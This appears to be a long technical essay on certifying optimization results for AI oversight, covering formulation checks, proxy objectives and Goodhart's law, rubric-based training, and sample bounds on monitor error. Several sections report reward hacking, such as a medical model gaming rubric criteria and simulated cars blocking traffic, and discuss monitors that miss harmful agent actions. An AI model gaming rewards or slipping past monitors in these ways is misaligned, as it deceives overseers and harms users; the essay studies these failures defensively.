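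If someone typed the number 3 directly into the code, the formulation ignores C's listed time. Another test can catch this by raising the listed time to, say, a million minutes and checking that the optimum equals the best value without C. The correct value is then 160, but the faulty formulation still returns 280.

The tests also cannot detect an error that multiplies the whole objective by a positive constant. Li and Hai call this harmless because it doesn't change which plan is best. It is harmless for choosing a plan, but not for checking the plan against a fixed safety threshold. If every harm score is half what it should be, {B, C} appears to leave 30 points unreviewed instead of 60, and passes a threshold of 50 that it should fail.

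The zero rate of false flags also depends on the tester knowing each number's role. In practice, a language model reads the roles from the problem description and sometimes gets them wrong. When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the formulations for NL4OPT, the tests flagged 155 of the 562 that had the right optimal value. About a quarter of the flagged formulations had real defects, and the rest were false alarms from misread roles. With a stricter rule for when to apply them, the tests raised far fewer false alarms but also detected fewer errors.

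A language model used as a reviewer found more errors than the tests did. A majority vote of five reviews by DeepSeek-V4-flash flagged 93.2% of 132 faulty formulations and 11.7% of 60 correct ones. The tests flagged 47.7% of the faulty ones and none of the correct ones. The faulty formulations included 24 that the tests cannot detect even in theory, but half of those did not affect the choice of plan. Using both methods seems sensible, but only a failed test proves that a formulation contradicts the stated roles.

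### Comparing the mathematics with the code

Language models often write a formulation twice, first as mathematics for people to read and then as code for the solver. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ORSMT*, published a method in October for checking that the two describe the same problem. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values of the variables satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If $F_M$ is the set of plans that the mathematics allows and $F_C$ the set that the code allows, ORSMT asks:

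- Is there a plan in $F_M$ that is not in $F_C$?
- Is there a plan in $F_C$ that is not in $F_M$?
- Are there two plans in both sets that the two objectives rank differently?

If the answer is no each time, and at least one plan is feasible, the mathematics and the code agree on every plan. Otherwise, the SMT solver returns a plan or a pair of plans as a counterexample. For example, if the mathematics lists 30 minutes for C and the code lists 3, the solver answers the second question with {A, B, C}. The comparison covers only the actual decisions, so two versions can match even if one uses extra helper variables.

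One IndustryOR problem shows why comparing the code with the mathematics can catch more than running the code. The task was to choose how many boats, planes, trains and trucks to make with limited wood and steel. The mathematics required at least as many planes as boats, but the code reversed the inequality. Both versions have the same optimum, 89 trains and nothing else, with a value of 623, which is also the reference answer. ReLoop accepted the code with full confidence. ORSMT found that one plane and no boats satisfies the mathematics but not the code, and that one boat, one train and no planes satisfies the code but not the mathematics.

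ORSMT can also repair mismatches by generating new code from the mathematics, or new mathematics from the code, without a language model. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 3,034 problems, with one output from each of six sizes of Qwen2.5, an older family of language models.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code match | 43.2% | 88.2% |
| They match and the answer is correct | 25.2% | 40.2% |

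The first row improves much more than the second because generating one version from the other produces a match even if the original was wrong. After the repairs, nearly half of all outputs had matching mathematics and code but a wrong answer, up from 18%. The share of matched outputs with a correct answer fell from 58% to 46%. A match is therefore weak evidence that the formulation is right, and weaker still if a program produced the match automatically.

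With a ten-second limit, ORSMT's logical checks reached a verdict on 94.6% of the problems, but on only 4 of the 14 with at least 1,000 constraints. Its certificates are the SMT solver's verdicts and include no proof that a separate program could check. As a partial substitute, the researchers encoded the questions separately for two SMT solvers, which gave the same answer on all 110,366 questions that both could decide.

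### Requirements stated only in words

Mathematics and code can match and still omit a requirement, because the language model that wrote both may have left out the same sentence of the description each time. In another of the test problems, a travel company chooses how many of four tour packages to offer, at costs of 100, 200, 300 and 400 each. The description sets two capacity limits and two minimum quality levels. The smallest Qwen model left the quality requirements out of both versions, so the cheapest plan was to offer no tours.

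The mathematics and the code also differed, because the mathematics had only one of the capacity limits. Adding the other made them match, but the best plan was still to offer nothing. The optimum became 34 packages of the first type and 43 of the third, at a cost of 16,300, only after someone added the quality requirements. Comparing the mathematics with the code could not have revealed that these requirements were missing, since they were in neither.

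Once someone translates a requirement from the description into a formula, ORSMT can check whether any feasible plan violates it. For the tour company, offering nothing violates both quality requirements, so the check exposes the omission. In an audit of 654 pairs of mathematics and code, the method confirmed all the translated requirements for 293 pairs and found a violation of an explicit requirement in 54. Another 75 failed only on conditions about symmetry, and 232 remained undecided.

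Many of the formulas came from the benchmarks' reference formulations, which a user with a new problem won't have. If a language model writes the formulas instead, it may repeat the same mistake. A language model can also compare the formulation with the description line by line, but in a test on 1,452 plans, this check flagged 71% of those with wrong answers and also 43% of those with correct ones.

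A system's design can make part of the translation reliable. In the system that Li and Hai use, a language model first lists every number in the description, and a program checks that each one appears there. The language model then writes the formulation using labels such as "C's minutes" instead of numbers, and another program fills in the values. This prevents a typing error from turning 30 into 3, but the language model can still use B's label where C's belongs or leave out the time limit.

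Certified reformulation covers a later step, in which someone rewrites a formulation to make it easier to solve. RPX checks such rewrites, and Zhang and colleagues mention a related system, FLARE, that verifies them by theorem proving. With a certificate for each step, an auditor can trace a solver's bound back through the rewritten problem and the code to the original mathematics, but still has to compare that mathematics with the description.

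For a safety requirement, the auditor can write the formula independently, before seeing the developer's formulation. In the review problem, this means taking the minutes from the log and writing

$$10x_A + 20x_B + 30x_C \le 50.$$

An SMT solver can then look for a plan that the developer's formulation allows but this formula forbids. If the developer entered 3 minutes for C, the solver finds {A, B, C}. The auditor is unlikely to make the same typing error, but both take the log's figures as given. If the log lists 3 minutes for C, or if its harm scores measure the wrong thing, the check passes despite the error.

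## When the objective is a proxy for what matters

The solver maximizes estimated harm, but the overseer cares about the harm that the agent's actions actually cause. Estimated harm is a proxy objective, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one people care about. Suppose whoever gave action A, the change to a server's access rights, a score of 60 did not know that the server holds customer records, and A's true harm is 200.

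The three actions then add up to 420 points of true harm. The certified plan {B, C} covers 220 of them, while {A, C} would cover 320. The formulation matches the developer's intent, and the proof is correct. But {B, C} leaves 200 points of true harm unreviewed. By the solver's figures it leaves only 60, so the plan passes a safety threshold of 130 that it should fail.

### The transfer bound

If we can limit the error of the objective, we can turn a solver's gap into a limit on the true shortfall. Let $P(x)$ be the proxy value of plan $x$ and $V(x)$ its true value, and suppose the two differ by at most $d$ on every feasible plan. The solver returns a plan $\hat x$ with a gap of at most $e$. If $x^*$ is the plan with the highest true value, the true shortfall splits into three terms:

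$$V(x^*) - V(\hat x) = \underbrace{V(x^*) - P(x^*)}_{\le\, d} + \underbrace{P(x^*) - P(\hat x)}_{\le\, e} + \underbrace{P(\hat x) - V(\hat x)}_{\le\, d} \;\le\; e + 2d.$$

The first and last terms are each the proxy's error on a single plan. The middle term is at most $e$ because the solver has proved that no feasible plan, including $x^*$, scores more than $e$ above $\hat x$. This inequality is the transfer bound.

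For {B, C}, the three terms are 140, −40 and 0, which add up to the true shortfall of 100. The largest error is 140, so the transfer bound allows a shortfall of 280 even though the gap is zero.

The true shortfall can be as large as the bound, $e + 2d$. Suppose the solver returns a plan that scores 95 when another plan scores 100, so $e = 5$, and the scores can be off by $d = 10$. If the returned plan is really worth 85 and the other 110, the shortfall is 25, which is 5 + 2 × 10. No smaller bound can be guaranteed from $e$ and $d$ alone.

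In the review problem the bound is loose, partly because the proxy's errors all go in one direction. If $P(x) - V(x)$ always lies in an interval of width $M$, we can add a constant to every score so that this interval is centred on zero. This doesn't change the ranking of the plans or the absolute gap, but it reduces the largest error to $M/2$, so the shortfall is at most $e + M$, which here is 140 instead of 280.

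Errors on actions that both plans include also cancel. If each action's score is off by at most $\delta$, the shortfall is at most $e + k\delta$, where $k$ is the number of actions in only one of the two plans. On a log with thousands of actions, $k$ can be large enough that small scoring errors matter much more than the gap.

Without a limit on the proxy's error, the certified gap implies nothing about true value. If A's true harm is $H$, for any $H$ above 100, {B, C} falls short by $H - 100$, but the certificate is the same for every $H$. A limit that holds everywhere is often unavailable. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, studied objectives for traffic control, insulin dosing and chatbots, among others, and found that proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

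### Early stopping can help or hurt

The search in the review problem found three incumbents in turn. Here is the value of each, first if A is the underrated action, and then if the scores are right about A but C's true harm is 300 instead of 120.

| Incumbent | Estimated harm covered | True harm covered if A is 200 | True harm covered if C is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 160 | 300 | 160 |
| {A, C} | 180 | 320 | 360 |
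| {B, C} | 220 | 220 | 400 |

If A is underrated, true value rises from 300 to 320 and then falls to 220, while the score rises throughout. An overseer who stopped the search after the first relaxation would get {A, B}, with a reported gap of 80. That set would cover 80 more points than the certified optimum.

This pattern is an example of Goodhart's law, commonly stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart was originally writing about monetary policy.

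If C is underrated, the same interruption is a serious mistake, because {A, B} covers 160 of 460 points and the certified optimum covers 400. Stopping early is therefore not protective in itself. It gives the overseer whichever plan the search found first, and the search order does not depend on which scores are wrong.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible outputs. The optimizer uses best-of-n selection, which draws $n$ outputs at random and keeps the one with the highest score. One proxy overrates two rare outputs of poor quality. As $n$ grows, true quality rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the selection concentrates on the worse of the two. Another proxy overrates the most common output, which is worthless. True quality then declines from the start, so the best choice is a single draw, which involves no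 optimization.

Quality can also fall first and recover later. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) studies the scores that reward models (programs trained to rate answers) give to correct and incorrect answers. With many draws, the top score tends to come from the group whose scores are more spread out. If correct answers score lower on average but their scores vary more, accuracy can dip and then recover at large $n$, and stopping early prevents the recovery. This pattern was rare with real reward models. A cautious stopping rule could still catch 57% of the cases where more draws would hurt, while leaving only 0.4% of problems in the group where stopping might be harmful.

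### Features that the objective leaves out

Some proxies are wrong because they omit something. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who cares about $L$ features of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. More of each feature is better, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. They prove in their first theorem that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted feature further to raise one in its objective.

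Suppose an overseer has 100 minutes for four kinds of checks, and each kind is worth the square root of the minutes spent on it. An equal split gives 25 minutes to each, for a total value of 5 + 5 + 5 + 5 = 20. If the objective counts only two of the four, the optimizer gives those two 50 minutes each and the others nothing. The proxy value rises from 10 to 14.1 while the true value falls from 20 to 14.1.

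The loss stops there because no check can get less than zero minutes. The second theorem gives conditions under which the loss is unlimited. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. Under these conditions, optimizing any fixed objective that omits a feature eventually leaves the person worse off than at the start, by an arbitrarily large amount. The theorem therefore fits a robot that can keep reshaping its surroundings better than it fits a solver choosing among review plans.

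Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work in their model. One is to hold every omitted feature at its current level, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is difficult in practice because the robot has to know what to leave alone. The other is to update the objective regularly, so that it always includes the features that currently matter most. This requires a robot that does not waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the updates. If the robot has no such restrictions, the best worst-case strategy is to switch it off immediately.

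### A provable stopping rule

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when to stop optimizing a proxy if we know roughly how far it is from the true objective. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from numerical rewards. We can describe a policy by listing how often it takes each action in each situation. A reward function is a list of the same length, and the policy's expected reward is the sum of the products of matching entries. Training is then a linear program, like the relaxations that a solver uses, and we can measure how far apart two reward functions are by the angle $\theta$ between their lists.

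At first, training moves the policy straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the true reward points within 90 degrees of the proxy, the true reward rises too. Eventually the policy reaches the edge of what is possible and has to turn and follow the edge. Each turn points the policy further away from the proxy's direction, and after some turn it may be lowering the true reward.

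Suppose a step makes an angle $\phi$ with the proxy $R_1$. The proxy gain per unit of distance is then $\lVert R_1\rVert\cos\phi$, where $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the length of the proxy's list (leaving out any part that no change of policy can affect). The true reward may lie up to $\theta$ further away from the step, and it can fall if $\phi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. This is the same as saying that $\cos\phi$ is less than $\sin\theta$, so the rule is to stop as soon as

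$$\frac{\text{gain in proxy reward}}{\text{distance moved}} \;<\; \sin\theta\,\lVert R_1\rVert.$$

For example, if the angle is 30 degrees, training should stop once a step gains less than half of what it would in the ideal direction.

The same geometry applies to the review problem, since the harm a plan covers is a sum over its actions. The list of estimates, (60, 100, 120), has length 167. If A's true harm is 200, the angle is 31 degrees and the rule stops the search when a step gains less than 86 points per unit of distance. Going from no plan to {A, B} gains 113 per unit, so the search takes that step. Going on to {A, C} would gain only 14, so the search stops at {A, B} and avoids the later fall to 220. If C is the underrated action instead, the angle is 23 degrees and the limit is 65, so the search still stops at {A, B} and covers 160 points instead of 400. This happens because the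 rule has to be safe for every true objective within the angle, including those for which continuing would have been fine.

Karwowski and colleagues found a similar loss in their experiments. They trained policies in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, on proxies at various angles from the true reward. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. Their rule prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The guarantee no longer holds if the true angle is larger than the one the user entered, so the rule, like the transfer bound, depends on a limit that someone has to supply.

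### Staying close to a trusted policy

Laidlaw and colleagues replace the limit on the largest error with a weaker requirement. They assume a trusted policy already exists, such as ordinary human driving, and that the proxy correlates with the true reward in the situations this policy encounters, though the proxy may be badly wrong in others.

Let $r$ be this correlation, and let $G_P$ and $G_V$ be a new policy's gains over the trusted one in proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations. Then

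$$G_V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(G_P - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

The chi-squared divergence $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies distribute their time over situations and actions. The inequality holds because the proxy is $r$ times the true reward plus an uncorrelated error with variance $1 - r^2$. Moving to a policy at distance $\chi^2$ can raise the average error by at most the square root in the formula, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from an increase in the true reward.

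For example, suppose the correlation is 0.8 and training raises the proxy by 1.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 4, then $\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)\chi^2}$ is 1.2, so true reward has improved by at least (1.5 − 1.2)/0.8, or about 0.4 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 9, the square root is 1.8 and the inequality no longer rules out a loss.

This suggests maximizing the proxy minus a penalty for distance from the trusted policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried it in five settings. The table below lists the median true reward over five runs (higher is better).

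| Setting | Trusted policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Robot watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

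In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. The trained cars blocked a motorway entrance, which let traffic already on the motorway move faster while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. The penalty prevented this kind of failure in all five settings. In the pandemic simulation, though, it achieved only about a ninth of the possible improvement, presumably because the best policy was far from the trusted one. These results also use the best penalty strength for each setting, which the researchers could identify because they knew the true reward.

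Wahi gives a simpler inequality for proxies whose error lies in an interval of width $M$. If $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the baseline, another measure of how much two probability distributions differ, then optimization changes the average error by at most

$$M\sqrt{K/2}.$$

The transfer bound has to allow for the full width $M$ because the solver may return any plan. A policy with divergence $K = 0.02$ can exploit at most a tenth of $M$, but this limit loosens quickly as $K$ grows. Picking the better of two random outputs gives a divergence of at most 0.19, which raises the limit to 31% of $M$. Picking the best of 16 raises it to 96%, so the inequality then rules out almost nothing.

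Distance from the baseline also doesn't determine how much harm an optimizer does. Wahi compares two sets of policies on a problem where the proxy overrates one of three outputs. The policies in one set diverge from the baseline by up to 0.28 but move away from the overrated output. Those in the other set diverge by at most 0.013 but exploit the proxy more, because they move towards that output.

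### Experiments on language models

Many developers now train language models with rubrics, which are checklists that another language model uses to grade answers. The reward is usually a weighted sum of the criteria that an answer meets. In 2026, two groups tracked this reward during training, along with a measure not used for training.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports on training a small model, Qwen3-4B, to answer medical questions. The model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on rubrics like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by doctors, such as whether the answer clearly tells the user to seek emergency care. A language model graded both, so the second measure is also a proxy, though a better one. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the doctors'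 criteria for that case.

A weighted sum lets high scores on easy criteria offset a low score on a crucial one. The researchers showed this before any training by editing the model's answers and rescoring them. Mentioning a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

Early stopping would have had to come almost immediately, because in a repeat of the experiment the score on the doctors' criteria dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps. A KL penalty for departing from the original model restored the score only when the penalty was strong enough to prevent the model from learning. But a general policy of stopping at once would have lost the 16-point gain in appropriateness that the researchers measured when they trained models for writing tasks in the same way.

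In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model using a cheap judge and, every 20 steps, graded it on other questions using a stronger judge from another developer. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell more than 20 points from its peak.

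Their remedy is to ignore a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model cannot rely on satisfying the same ones every time. Here are the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Questions | Rubric in training | Peak | Average over steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | All criteria | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medical | About half dropped | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | All criteria | 67.5 | 50.4 |
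| Science | About half dropped | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping criteria reduced the decline, but stopping at the peak would have helped more. On the science questions, even the ordinary model at its peak scored 10 points above the late average with criteria dropout. Finding the peak requires the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much per use, but running it once every 20 steps is affordable.

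The proxy alone is not enough to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) tests stopping rules for services that train many models. It finds that training loss never rises in either healthy or failing runs, so no rule based only on loss can fully separate them. One rule stopped every run at a fixed point, so its accuracy equaled the share of runs that were failing. Stopping based on separate evaluations worked much better if they were frequent. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computation, while evaluating after every 30% saved less than 1%.

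### Deliberate limits, better objectives and constraints

Some researchers conclude that developers should deliberately limit optimization. Maier, Maier and David (2025, *Take Goodhart Seriously*) argue that no formal objective fully captures what the developers of a general-purpose AI system want, and that a bound on the shortfall in the stated objective therefore doesn't bound the shortfall in the real goal. They draw on theorems about what happens when an optimizer keeps only the options with the highest proxy values. The outcome seems to depend mainly on whether extreme values of the proxy's error are more common than extreme values of the goal.

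Suppose true values range from 0 to 100, and one plan in 500 has a score that is 1,000 points too high. If only a few plans are compared, the one with the highest score is probably good. If 100,000 are compared, it is one of the 200 or so overrated plans, which are no better than average unless the errors are related to quality. If large errors tend to occur on harmful plans, further optimization makes the result worse. The theorems cover particular families of probability distributions, but Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI. Since nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to make results worse, they call for limiting it, for instance by stopping early with a safety margin.

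However, we can't use the argument to choose a limit if we don't know the turning point. A low limit may exclude most of the benefit, as in the case where C is underrated, and a high one may take effect too late, as it would have for the medical model after 50 steps.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related case for limiting capability. It considers agents in complex environments that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. An agent that acts at random is useless but mostly harmless, because causing a disaster takes skill. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable agent causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's capability to the right degree avoids the catastrophe and still produces valuable results. A solver with a zero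 gap also maximizes its objective, but in the review problem it can only choose among eight selections, so the worst it can do is waste the overseer's time.

Quantilizers, which Taylor proposed in 2016, limit optimization in a way that guarantees a bound on expected harm. A quantilizer uses the proxy to rank the options a trusted baseline might choose, then picks at random from the top fraction $q$. No option becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as under the baseline, so the expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the baseline's, however wrong the proxy is. If the baseline has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has at most a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

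This guarantee needs no limit on the proxy's error, but it does need a baseline that is already safe. Accepting a solver's plan at a 20% gap does not provide this guarantee, because the plan returned depends on the solver's search order, and on a long log a random baseline might almost never have chosen that plan.

The form of the limit can also matter. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of rewards with frequent extreme values, best-of-n selection avoids the severe failures that can occur in training with a KL penalty.

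The main objection to all of these limits is that improving the objective would help more. In the review problem, the solver would return {A, C} for any estimate of A above 100, so the estimate can be far from 200 and still lead to the right choice. The medical experiment offers some support for the objection. Halving the maximum answer length barely changed the score on the doctors' criteria, from 26.0 to 27.1. Another change grouped the rubric's criteria so that an answer earns credit only if it meets a whole group, and fails if it does something like delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the doctors' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and also improved the rubric score.

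Other work repairs the rubrics themselves. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs them before training, and *CARE* (2026) updates them when the model finds new ways to exploit them. Such repairs may have diminishing returns. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline in quality but helps less each time.

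A constraint can also help without correcting any score. One example is the earlier rule that the overseer must review A. Here is the true harm covered under each approach, with a quantilizer that picks at random from the two highest-scoring of the three two-action plans:

| Approach | Plan | If A is 200 | If C is 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the first relaxation | {A, B} | 300 | 160 |
| Search until the gap is zero | {B, C} | 220 | 400 |
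| Quantilizer | {A, C} or {B, C} | 270 on average | 380 on average |
| Require A, then search until the gap is zero | {A, C} | 320 | 360 |

The constraint gives the best plan if A is underrated, but loses 40 points if C is. Wahi similarly argues that an AI agent with no access to a test's stored answers cannot copy them, whatever its reward. But a constraint protects only against errors that someone anticipated. Laidlaw and colleagues also object that constraints shift the difficulty from designing the reward to designing the constraints. If the developer had required B instead of A, the solver would still have returned {B, C} with a valid certificate, leaving 200 points of harm unreviewed.

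## When the bound is computed on training data

Harm estimates often come from a monitor, a program fitted to past cases that flags or scores an agent's actions. An exact solver can fit the monitor and prove that no other allowed monitor makes fewer errors on those cases. The error rate on past cases serves as a proxy for the error rate on future ones. Statistical methods can bound the gap between the two rates, but only if the past cases resemble a random sample of the future ones.

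Suppose a developer has ten monitors, each of which misses 10% of harmful actions. The developer doesn't know this rate, so they test each monitor on 50 harmful actions and keep the one with the fewest misses. Each monitor misses five of the 50 on average, but the lowest of the ten counts averages about two (if the monitors' misses are independent), so the developer can expect to report a miss rate of about 4%. A certificate that no other monitor had fewer misses on the test would be correct, but the chosen monitor will still miss 10% of harmful actions in use. If the safety threshold is a 5% miss rate, the chosen monitor passes about 69% of the time, even though the true miss rate of all ten exceeds the threshold.

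### The optimizer's curse

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, list several names for this effect, including the optimizer's curse, optimization bias and, in machine learning, overfitting. It appears whenever someone optimizes an average over a sample. Suppose we want the decision $x$ with the lowest expected cost $\mathbb{E}f(x,\xi)$, where $\xi$ is something random, such as tomorrow's demand. We usually can't compute the expectation exactly, so we draw $n$ samples and minimize the average cost over them:

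$$z_n^* = \min_x \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(x,\xi_i).$$

This is called sample average approximation. A solver can close the gap on this problem completely, but Mak, Morton and Wood (1999), in *Monte Carlo Bounding Techniques for Determining Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, prove that the resulting value is too optimistic on average. Let $x^*$ be the truly best decision and $z^*$ its expected cost. On every sample, the minimum is no higher than the average cost of $x^*$. Nobody used the sample to choose $x^*$, so its average cost over many samples is exactly $z^*$, and therefore

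$$\mathbb{E}\,z_n^* \le z^*.$$

They also prove that the bias never increases as the sample size grows. An average over $n+1$ samples equals the average of the $n+1$ averages that each leave one sample out. Minimizing those averages separately never gives a higher result, on average, than minimizing them together. The bias is largest when $n = 1$, because the decision then has to suit only one outcome, as if a shop could choose its order after seeing the day's demand. For the ten monitors, the bias is about 6 points with 50 test cases each and 0.7 points with 5,000.

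### Estimating the gap from fresh samples

The solver's gap compares a decision with the best one for the sample. Mak and colleagues use the bias to estimate the gap for the true distribution instead. They take a candidate decision $\hat x$, draw a fresh batch of samples, and compute

$$G_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(\hat x,\xi_i) \;-\; \min_x \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n f(x,\xi_i).$$

The first term is correct on average because $\hat x$ does not depend on the fresh batch. The second is too low on average, as shown above, so on average $G_n$ is at least as large as the true gap. If the estimates from 30 independent batches have mean $\bar G$ and standard deviation $s$, we can be about 95% confident that the true gap is at most $\bar G + 1.7\,s/\sqrt{30}$.

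Both terms use the same batch, so if demand happens to be high in it, both costs rise and most of the error cancels. In a problem of positioning a freight carrier's fleet, with a cost of about 254,000, this gave a limit of 187 on the gap, compared with 2,616 when the two terms were estimated from separate samples.

On three of the four test problems, the limit was at most 0.2% of the cost. The fourth concerned capacity in a telecommunications network, with about $10^{70}$ possible combinations of demands. Even with 1,000 samples per batch and 44 hours of computing, the limit was 8%. Some of that 8% may come from the estimate's bias. In the example with ten monitors, the true gap is zero because all ten are equally good. But on a fresh batch of 50 cases, the chosen monitor misses 10% on average and the luckiest of the ten misses 4%, so the estimated gap averages 6 points.

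Solving 30 extra problems can take a lot of computation, so Bayraksan and Morton (2005), in *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs*, developed versions that need only one or two batches.

The method needs a correction if the objective measures the worst cases instead of the average, as safety objectives often do. A common choice is conditional value-at-risk, for example the average cost in the worst 10% of cases. *Assessing solution quality in risk-averse stochastic programs* (van Beesten, Koning and Morton, 2024) shows that the usual estimate of the candidate's cost is then too low on average, so the estimated gap may also be too low.

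For example, suppose a decision's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The average cost in the worst tenth of cases is 95. If we have only ten samples, the worst tenth is the single largest one, which averages 91. To correct this, van Beesten and colleagues write the risk of a random cost $Y$ as

$$\min_u \Big( u + \tfrac{1}{0.1}\,\mathbb{E}\max(0,\,Y-u) \Big)$$

and choose the cutoff $u$ using a second, independent sample. In the example, the best cutoff is 90 and gives 95. A cutoff of 80 gives 100, which is too high but on the safe side. As the second sample grows, the cutoff approaches the best one and this error disappears.

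### From training error to true error

For a finite list of candidate models, we can also limit the difference between training error and true error directly. For a single model that nobody chose using the data, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that its error rate on $n$ random examples differs from its true error rate by more than $d$. That chance is at most $2e^{-2nd^2}$. If there are $K$ models, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most $K$ times as large. Setting this to 5% gives

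$$d = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

With 2,000 examples, $d$ is 3.0 percentage points for a single model and 6.6 for a million. The second figure holds for all the million models at once, so it also covers the one that the solver picks. By the transfer bound, a model with a gap of $e$ on the training data is within $e + 13.2$ points of the best model in the class, with 95% confidence. (This can be tightened to about $e + 9.7$, because the truly best model doesn't depend on the sample and needs only the single-model limit.)

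A larger class of models loosens the limit. A decision tree of depth 4 has up to 15 questions and 16 endpoints. With 50 possible yes-or-no questions and two possible labels, there are at most $50^{15} \times 2^{16}$ trees, and $d$ is 13.6 points for 2,000 examples. For the same number of examples, $d$ is 9.6 points at depth 3 and 19.2 at depth 5. Allowing deeper trees lets the solver reach a lower training error, but that error is then weaker evidence about new cases.

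All these figures assume that future cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Total variation distance, a common measure of how much a distribution has changed, is the largest change in the probability of any event. At a distance of 0.1, a model's error rate can rise or fall by up to 10 percentage points. Suppose a tenth of an agent's harmful actions change from deleting files to changing access rights. The error rate rises by 10 points for a monitor that catches every deletion and misses every access change, and falls by 10 points for a monitor with the opposite strengths. The shift can therefore add 20 points to the gap in error rate between the chosen model and the best one.

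The table compares these effects with the value of closing a solver's last percentage point of gap, for a million candidate models.

| Solver's gap | Training examples | Shift | Distance from the best model is at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2,000 | none | 14.2 points |
| 0 | 2,000 | none | 13.2 points |
| 1 point | 4,000 | none | 10.4 points |
| 1 point | 2,000 | 0.1 | 34.2 points |
| 0 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 33.2 points |

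Doubling the data improves the guarantee almost four times as much as closing the gap. If the solver reports a relative gap, closing the last 1% matters even less, since 1% of a 10% error rate is a tenth of a percentage point. The developer would need about 350,000 examples to reduce the sampling term from 13.2 points to 1.

These are worst-case limits, and actual losses are usually much smaller. Whether exact fitting helps on new data is therefore a question for experiments.

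### Do optimal decision trees predict better?

Researchers have studied this most thoroughly for decision trees, with conflicting results. Some found that optimal trees had the 1 to 2 point advantage mentioned earlier, while others found them less accurate than greedy trees on new data. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) reviewed these studies in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* and concluded that the studies differed mainly in whether greedy trees had the same depth limit as optimal ones. One study let greedy trees grow to depth 30 and compared them with optimal trees of depth 4 or less.

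They then ran the largest comparison so far, on 109 public datasets with between 250 and 100,000 examples and two classes each. They divided each dataset into five parts and used each part once as test data. The greedy method was CART, which resembles C4.5. They tuned tree size for both methods by cross-validation, which means fitting on part of the training data, testing on the rest, and repeating with different parts.

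With the same depth limit, the optimal trees were more accurate than CART's on the test data, by an average of 1.3 points at depth 3, 1.6 at depth 4 and 1.7 at depth 5. Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth 5, but its trees were five times as large. The main advantage of optimal trees is therefore that they are small for their accuracy, which matters if a person has to read them.

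On small training sets, untuned optimal trees were less accurate on new data than greedy trees of the same depth. Tuning reversed this, and the choice of tuning method did not significantly affect accuracy. The untuned trees were also optimal on their training data, so a certificate of optimality could not have revealed their lower accuracy on new data.

The choice of objective also mattered. Greedy methods usually choose questions by a proxy such as Gini impurity, which measures how mixed the classes are in each part of the data, and this works better for them than using accuracy directly. The opposite is true for exact solvers. Trees with provably optimal impurity were significantly less accurate on new data than trees with provably optimal training accuracy.

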